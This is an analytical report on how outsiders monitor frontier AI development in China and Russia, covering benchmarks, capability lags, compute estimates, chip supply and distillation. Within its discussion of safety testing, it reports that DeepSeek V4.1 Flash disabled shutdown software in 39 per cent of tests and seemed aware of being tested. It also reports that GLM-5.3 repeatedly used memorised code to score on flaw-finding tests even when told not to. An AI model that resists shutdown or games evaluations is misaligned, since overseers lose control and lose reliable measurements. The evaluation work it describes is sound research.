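# Monitoring frontier AI development in China, Russia and other countries outside the West, and what scientific academies can add

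## Why is frontier AI harder to see in some countries than in others?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. In late 2026, American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, a group of Chinese companies follows some months behind, and Russia, the Gulf states and India run smaller efforts. The size of the American lead over China matters to policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes that passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

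A developer makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until it has learned the patterns in a very large body of data. Compute is the computing power this takes, and analysts measure it in chips, electrical power or arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, from China's Alibaba. Both were flagship models of 2025, and by these figures Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute.

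Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machines and change it. Other models are closed, and users can reach them only through the developer's app or a paid connection. Even for open-weight models, the training data and code usually stay private.

Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad. The United States imposed its main controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. According to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, American and allied rules now cover the best AI chips, the fast memory used with them, and the equipment and software for making both.

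### The builders, and roughly where they stand

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. The big technology companies include Alibaba (the Qwen models), Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. The start-ups include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM), MiniMax and StepFun. There are also non-profit and university laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

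Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. The nine-month figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which presents it as where the gap may be heading. The same article gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on a widely used index, against 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sources also disagree on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3 per cent of the score on one benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

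For Russia, the most readily available figures come from the people who build the models. Anton Frolov runs generative AI at Sberbank, the bank behind the GigaChat model. He told Feshchuk (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about six months and the top American ones by perhaps twelve. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, also puts the gap with China at half a year in Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*, and adds that Chinese companies face practically no limits on computing power. That claim is hard to reconcile with the chip shortages that nearly every study of China reports, and it is convenient for a company that is behind. The Russian figures are probably best read as the smallest gap that Sberbank can defend in public.

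### Five things an observer may want to know

"How far along is China?" bundles together several questions, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

| What an observer wants to know | Traces in public | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building | Many: model releases, company records, research papers | Teams that publish nothing |
| With what resources | Some: chip sales, data-centre sites, spending plans | Rented or smuggled chips; how much goes to training |
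| How capable the result is | Many, once a model is released | Models that the developer keeps in-house |
| How safely the developer handles it | Few: published policies, tests of released models | Internal controls, security of the weights, accidents |
| What the state intends | Much text: plans, speeches, regulations | Which of the stated goals the leadership will pay for |

Even where frontier AI is easiest to see, somebody has to be looking. When DeepSeek's R1 model shocked investors in January 2025, Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Yet specialists had followed DeepSeek from early on, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, and researchers around the world already knew some of its methods, although the company was overlooked in the wider American discussion.

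Resources are harder to see because the evidence is indirect and people count different things. Luong cites one estimate that China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and another that puts Chinese capital spending at $98 billion. 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*, a Slovak report, gives Russia 1.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, China 30.9 and the United States 50.4. These totals include data centres of every kind, even those that store photographs and process bank payments, so a country with a large total could still have very little compute for frontier training.

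Safety practices leave the least public evidence. Anyone who downloads a model can test whether it helps with dangerous requests, but can't learn from the download who could have stolen the weights before release, what the developer's own tests found, or whether anyone had the authority to stop the launch. Information beyond the download tends to come from individuals. One GigaChat developer told the New York Times that Russian security services monitor whether its answers respect "traditional values", according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*. This is some evidence of political control over the model, but not of whether it is handled safely.

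### Why visibility differs between countries

Ambiguous terms can make a country's AI goals hard to determine. Official Chinese documents use a term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, that can be translated as "general AI" or as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across the board. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, reads it as AGI and concludes that the Party has made AGI a top-priority project. Luong argues that in Chinese documents the term means broadly capable AI, without implying a comparison to human intelligence, and that the aim is largely industrial productivity.

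Two careful readers of the same published policy therefore reach quite different conclusions about China. Johnson shows convincingly that Beijing's city government adopted measures for "general" AI in 2023 and that a state-backed institute for it dates from 2020. Johnson's argument about the national plan of August 2025 is weaker, because the passages quoted from it concern agents, scientific models and new business methods, and Johnson infers the link to AGI. Qian describes a common error that applies here, mistaking an ambition in a central document for an achievement.

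Company law also affects how much outsiders can see. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outsiders can learn that its 2025 revenue was $105 million, a figure that appears in an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private companies have no comparable duty to the public. This limits what outsiders can learn about US companies too, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in October 2026, though both were preparing to list.

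Legal risk also discourages people in some countries from talking. Since a 2023 revision, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", without defining those interests. An engineer in Shenzhen therefore has good reason not to discuss chip supplies with a foreign caller. Russian prosecutors declared The Moscow Times "undesirable" in 2024, so people inside Russia can be prosecuted for working with it. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) carries the byline "Moscow Times Reporter" and no name. Some Russian sources still disclose information, though. Most of what that article reports about the damage comes from Yandex, the Russian internet company whose sites Ukrainian drones hit, and from the Russian business press.

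Sanctions and export controls are meant to limit a rival's compute, but they also give everyone in the supply chain a reason to hide the compute that gets through. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese companies, which Tom's Hardware calls an open secret, and counts of chips in China do not include the chips in those data centres. For Russia, *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, concedes that nobody can rule out deliveries of Nvidia chips by back routes. It infers that Russia lacks the chips from the quality of Russian models, which ought to be better if Russia had them. That inference is reasonable, but it would fail if the chips had gone to a project that releases nothing.

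Outsiders can find the models Chinese developers publish more easily than they can follow those developers' everyday conversations. China blocks the leading Western chatbots and Hugging Face, the American site where developers around the world share models, but Chinese developers post their models there anyway because they want foreign users. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, still works in China. Qian notes that WeChat and Rednote, two of the big Chinese platforms, block automated collection from outside. A researcher who wants to follow informal discussion among Chinese AI engineers therefore needs an account, a knowledge of Chinese and probably some personal contacts.

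On some questions, Chinese laboratories are more transparent than American ones. In a table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as "Unknown". For DeepSeek-R1 it gives 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP and marks the figure "Confident". Nationality explains little of this difference. OpenAI's one open-weight model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, also has a "Confident" figure, and Alibaba's closed Qwen Plus is listed as "Unknown". Luong explains that American companies treat their training methods as trade secrets and keep the weights private to protect those secrets. Outsiders can still read the English-language press about an American company and talk to former staff, who face a lawsuit at worst.

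Much of what outsiders can see of Chinese AI therefore depends on companies' business decision to publish their models. Companies could reverse that decision, and some already have in part. MERICS observes that many of them publish slightly older models and keep their most advanced commercial ones closed, and Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 is available only as a closed service. Observers who judge China by the models they can download may therefore be assessing older work.

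### Who does the watching

Research institutes do most of the public monitoring. Epoch AI compiles measurements of models, while MERICS in Berlin, GovAI, Stanford University's policy researchers and the Jamestown Foundation, which published Johnson's article, read Chinese sources closely. They show their evidence, so others can challenge it, but they have no special access. Journalists reach people the institutes do not, and in late 2026 they reported that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it lacked chips.

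Only AI companies can see how people use their services. A developer can therefore look for signs of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, such as accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic described new defences against distillation in October 2026. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it. Outsiders cannot inspect the usage logs to check an accusation, and the company making it competes with the company it accuses.

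Government evaluators test some models. The American evaluator, CAISI, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released" but still behind the American frontier. Intelligence agencies also use satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. They publish almost none of what they learn, so the public cannot tell whether they know much more than Epoch AI does.

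### Monitoring is not verification

Monitoring means gathering evidence about a programme, with or without its owner's consent. Verification means checking a particular declaration or commitment well enough that a party who distrusts whoever made it can rely on the result.

In August 2026, Zhipu announced that its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, as reported in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). An analyst who records the announcement, the date and the score is monitoring, and learns that Zhipu released a model and what Zhipu would like people to think of it. To verify the claim, a tester whom both companies' rivals trust would have to run the same benchmark on both models under the same conditions and find that GLM-5.3 again scored higher. Zhipu could not prevent the tester from running GLM-5.3, which is open-weight,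 but the tester would need access from Anthropic to run Mythos 5, which is closed. Verification is worthwhile because developers' own scores are unreliable. Meinhardt and colleagues report CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently under independent testing.

A government's promise to keep every training run in its territory below an agreed size would be even harder to check, because there would be nothing to download. Satellite images and chip counts might make a breach look more or less likely, but a distrustful rival would want to see the chips, the power records or the computer logs, and it would need that government's consent to see them.

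People inside a programme can also tell colleagues abroad about it, and scientific academies are one of the older channels for that. An academy of sciences is a national body of elected scientists that honours achievement and usually advises the government. Some academies, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also run research institutes. According to Johnson, the Chinese academy's Institute of Software opened a centre for general-AI software in 2024.

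## What do published models reveal about their developers?

An open-weight model is a set of files, usually downloaded from Hugging Face. The largest files hold the weights, and a small configuration file describes the architecture, meaning the number of layers of calculation, their size and how they connect. The developer normally adds a technical report on how it trained the model and how the model scored on standard tests. An outsider with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge or permission.

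CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, loaded them onto CAISI's cloud servers and used the settings that Z.ai recommends. They repeated two tests from Z.ai's report, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and got matching results. This check matters because a badly configured model looks weaker than it is. On CAISI's other mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without instructions that Z.ai had written for the model. CAISI never sent a question to Z.ai's own service, so Z.ai could not see the questions or answer them with a different version of the model.

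An outsider can also alter the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, estimates that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. A tester could use such a version to find out what a model can do without its safeguards, although CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place.

Running a model can also reveal political choices. CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and found that, on one measure, its answers matched about 26 per cent of a list of Communist Party talking points. The score is evidence of political control over the model, but it doesn't show whether a regulator demanded those answers or Moonshot chose them as a precaution.

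### Estimating the compute behind a model

If the technical report gives two particular numbers, an outsider can estimate the size of the training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs two operations with each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

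The word "active" matters because many large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts". Such a model contains many separate blocks of parameters, and each token passes through only a few of them. Moonshot's technical report for Kimi K2, the 2025 model on which Kimi K2 Thinking builds, gives about 1 trillion parameters in total, 32 billion of them active for any one token, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The estimate is therefore:

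6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total parameters would make the figure about 31 times too high. Luong estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about five times as much compute as the correct figure, and Grok 4 about 170 times as much.

People outside Moonshot can count the parameters in the published files and see from the configuration how many are active, but they can't count the training tokens. If the true number of tokens were 31 trillion, the compute would double and the published files would look the same.

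The formula also covers only the main training run, leaving out failed runs, small experiments, and the later training that teaches a model to reason step by step or use tools. The estimate is best read as a minimum for the total compute the developer used on the model, provided that the developer reported the token count truthfully. For a closed model with no technical report, outsiders have neither of the numbers the formula needs.

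### What government testers found

Most of what outsiders learn from the weights comes from testing. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
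|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert-level science questions | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
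| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |

On two more mathematics contests, all four models scored between 92 and 99 per cent. Tests that nearly every model passes can no longer show which models are ahead.

V4 Pro kept up in science and mathematics but fell well behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not freely available to train on. The results in the table fit two explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, although V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public. Or the model may actually be weaker at long tasks that take many steps.

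Results were similar for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, significantly below the older Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.

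In July CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21 two weeks earlier, so a gap of a few points between reports probably means little.) The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, with any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it with an average of 20.

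The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker is already inside.

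### How many months behind?

The capability lag turns scores like these into a length of time, and the first step is to reduce many scores to one. CAISI adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different questions. It gives every model i an ability θ_i and every task j a difficulty δ_j, and assumes that the chance of success is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

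A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

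The last step is to find the earlier American model with about the same ability. For V4 Pro this was GPT-5, released eight months before, so CAISI reported a lag of about eight months.

A single ability score assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, which is only roughly true. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics but lost to it badly in hacking. The measured lag therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a developer can shorten it by choosing the mix. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models only two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek itself reported a longer lag, writing that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months.

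The British institute tests models more directly, but only on cyber skills. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

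Two careful estimates of how far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, lags on cyber tasks differ by about two to three months. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, puts the model about four months behind, according to Business Standard's *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from cyber benchmarks.

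| Who and when | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4, by its own account | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models in general | about 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| NIST, by October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | about 4 |
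| Barry, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 |

Some of these comparisons are between open and closed models, and others are between Chinese and American ones. For now that makes little difference, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The date of the comparison matters more, because a new Chinese model narrows the gap on the day it appears and the next American release widens it again. A model can therefore fall in the rankings without becoming worse, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. It ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

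Whether the gap is growing is even less certain than its size. CAISI's chart shows it widening, while an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares the two and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That may be so, but CAISI chose its tests beforehand and explains its method, which makes the result hard to manipulate. The more practical objection is that nobody else can repeat the tests CAISI keeps private. UK AISI found the gap on cyber tasks narrowing from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. It also warns that the open models it compared had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured.

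A few tests show no lag. In November an Israeli security firm tested two Chinese open-weight models against five American commercial ones on web applications with planted flaws, which were built for the test so that no model could have seen them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, and the best American model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. However, the firm ran every model inside its own attack system, which may have made up for some of a weaker model's faults, and it tested no model from Anthropic.

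A lag of roughly four to eight months in mid-2026 is a fair summary of these results. That range is too wide to show whether the lag is shrinking or growing, so it can't support a policy that depends on which is true.

### What the tests miss

A model can score well because it remembers the answer. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. In other tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the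 problem inflates scores for both open and closed models.

Tests of published models also can't measure the models that a company keeps to itself. The lag is calculated from release dates, but a company may finish a model long before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of how people could misuse it. Chinese companies may also hold models back, in which case comparing public releases would overstate or understate the gap between the laboratories. Qian describes the worry this uncertainty causes in Washington. Evaluations have put Chinese models behind for a year, yet many people there suspect a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss and that no test of a downloaded model could confirm or rule out.

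Outsiders mostly have to test the safety of published models themselves. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI measured all three. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

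In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with members from Tsinghua University, published a safety assessment of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It is unusual for a Chinese group to publish such an assessment of a Chinese model. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was coming, but in only 2 per cent when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no special access and did not immediately answer a request for comment.

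### Distillation as evidence

Test scores measure a model, but observers usually want to know about its developer. Distillation makes the scores weaker evidence about the developer, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers can publish a better model than its own research and compute would have produced.

The technique is common, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, the American agencies that complained about Chinese companies called it legitimate and useful in itself. They object to companies using it in secret, on a very large scale and against a competitor's rules.

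On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*.

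Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports allegations that Moonshot had used American models since at least mid-2025 to improve Kimi's software engineering and mathematics, and that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason step by step. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's well-known figure for its training costs, saying it omits the true cost of the data.

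American companies' usage logs can show that somebody is collecting a model's answers in bulk. Some accounts send requests day and night without the pauses a human user would take. New subscriptions reach their maximum use almost at once, and groups of accounts change their behaviour together. Many of the requests come through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the country of origin. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts with more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Investigators need other evidence or inference to say who is collecting the answers and whether they were used to train a particular model.

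China has denied the accusation, and several leading laboratories deny relying on distillation. The public can see the agencies' totals, their description of the methods and their list of warning signs, but not the logs. The House committee goes further than the agencies and concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Part of its evidence comes from classified briefings, so readers can't check that part either.

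The published numbers allow a rough test of how much distillation could explain. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that, too few to have replaced the main training run. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages, where a small amount of well-reasoned text can change a model's behaviour. Those are the stages the agencies describe in Moonshot's case.

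Published models give weak clues about how their developers trained them. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. A week later, government testers found it far behind at building cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a model distilled from theirs would have few examples to learn from. Another possible explanation is that Moonshot didn't train Kimi K3 for hacking.

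GLM-5.3 fits the distillation theory less well. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so Z.ai would have had trouble copying much from it and probably developed this ability largely through its own work.

A better test of the role of distillation may be under way. American companies have tightened their defences and now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Tom's Hardware reports that the change is troubling DeepSeek. If Chinese progress depended heavily on distillation, the lag ought to grow. But Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at around the same time, so if the lag grows in 2027, observers will have trouble telling which measure caused it.

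### Could the weights stop coming?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, citing how good the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A more capable model could give Z.ai grounds for a longer delay.

Business reasons could have the same effect. The House committee regards open release as a deliberate strategy to make foreign customers dependent and then charge them, and points to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The committee wants Americans to use fewer Chinese models, so it has reason to stress this risk. But the licences are real, and a government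 that sees its best models as strategic assets might well prefer to keep them at home.

If a company stopped publishing weights but still sold access, outsiders could keep testing its models through the paid service, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek. They would lose the parameter count, and with it the compute estimate, and the company would see every question. The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI gives an idea of such testing, because they published their first results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of how they accessed the model, they could run only a selection of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark and had a wider margin of error than any other model's. If Beijing also cut off foreign customers, outsiders would have only the older models they had already downloaded.

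## How can computing power be estimated from outside?

A company that stops publishing its models still needs chips to train them, and chips leave traces. Factories make them, traders ship them, and operators install them by the thousand in large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Analysts therefore estimate a country's compute by counting the chips that reach it, or by finding the buildings and working out how many chips each one holds.

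The common unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both divide a chip's top rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. They use the speed for 8-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up eight binary digits. For the H100, this is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half that speed, so it counts as roughly half an H100-equivalent.

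Rated speed is an incomplete measure of a chip's performance, because a chip without fast memory, good connections to other chips and reliable software spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a separate index for inference (using a finished model to answer requests) that takes memory and connections into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

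### Chips that China buys legally

Legal chip imports are the easiest to count, because they appear in customs records and the seller's accounts. In 2024 and early 2025, a large share were H20s, which Nvidia designed to fit within American export limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington began requiring a licence in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

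An export licence does not guarantee that the chips will be delivered. In early 2026 the United States began to license a more powerful chip, the H200, for export to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists the conditions. Applicants had to identify who would use the chips and certify, among other things, that total shipments to China would not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. On paper, these conditions would have given American officials an unusually good record of Chinese compute.

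Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia had received orders for H200s but had not shipped any. American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. An estimate based on licences or orders would therefore have been far too high. Such errors matter because three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

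### Chips that China makes

With Nvidia's official exports on hold, Huawei became the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Outsiders can't watch Huawei's production lines, so they look for the component in shortest supply and calculate how many chips Huawei could make with it.

That component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the memory available from each source.

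| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's total for Huawei is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100-equivalents. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

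Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000. Estimates for 2026 vary more. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million it expects for the United States. The estimates may differ partly because the think tank compares Huawei with all American production, while Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia alone. Huawei is far behind on either estimate.

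The memory count also helps with forecasting. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend mainly on smuggling and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output at that time. Watching CXMT's factories would therefore probably give earlier warning of a change than following Huawei's announcements.

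Chip counts probably overstate how much Huawei adds to China's capacity for training. Huawei designed the 950PR, which makes up half of its estimated production this year, for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request, where slower memory matters less. Developers also prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because Chinese chips run on software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented.

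### Chips that smugglers bring in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It is 90 per cent confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations of the amount smuggled.

One calculation counts chips that disappear from legal trade outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of such chips, about 90% of them in two cases. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. They explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China but allege that most of the servers went there.

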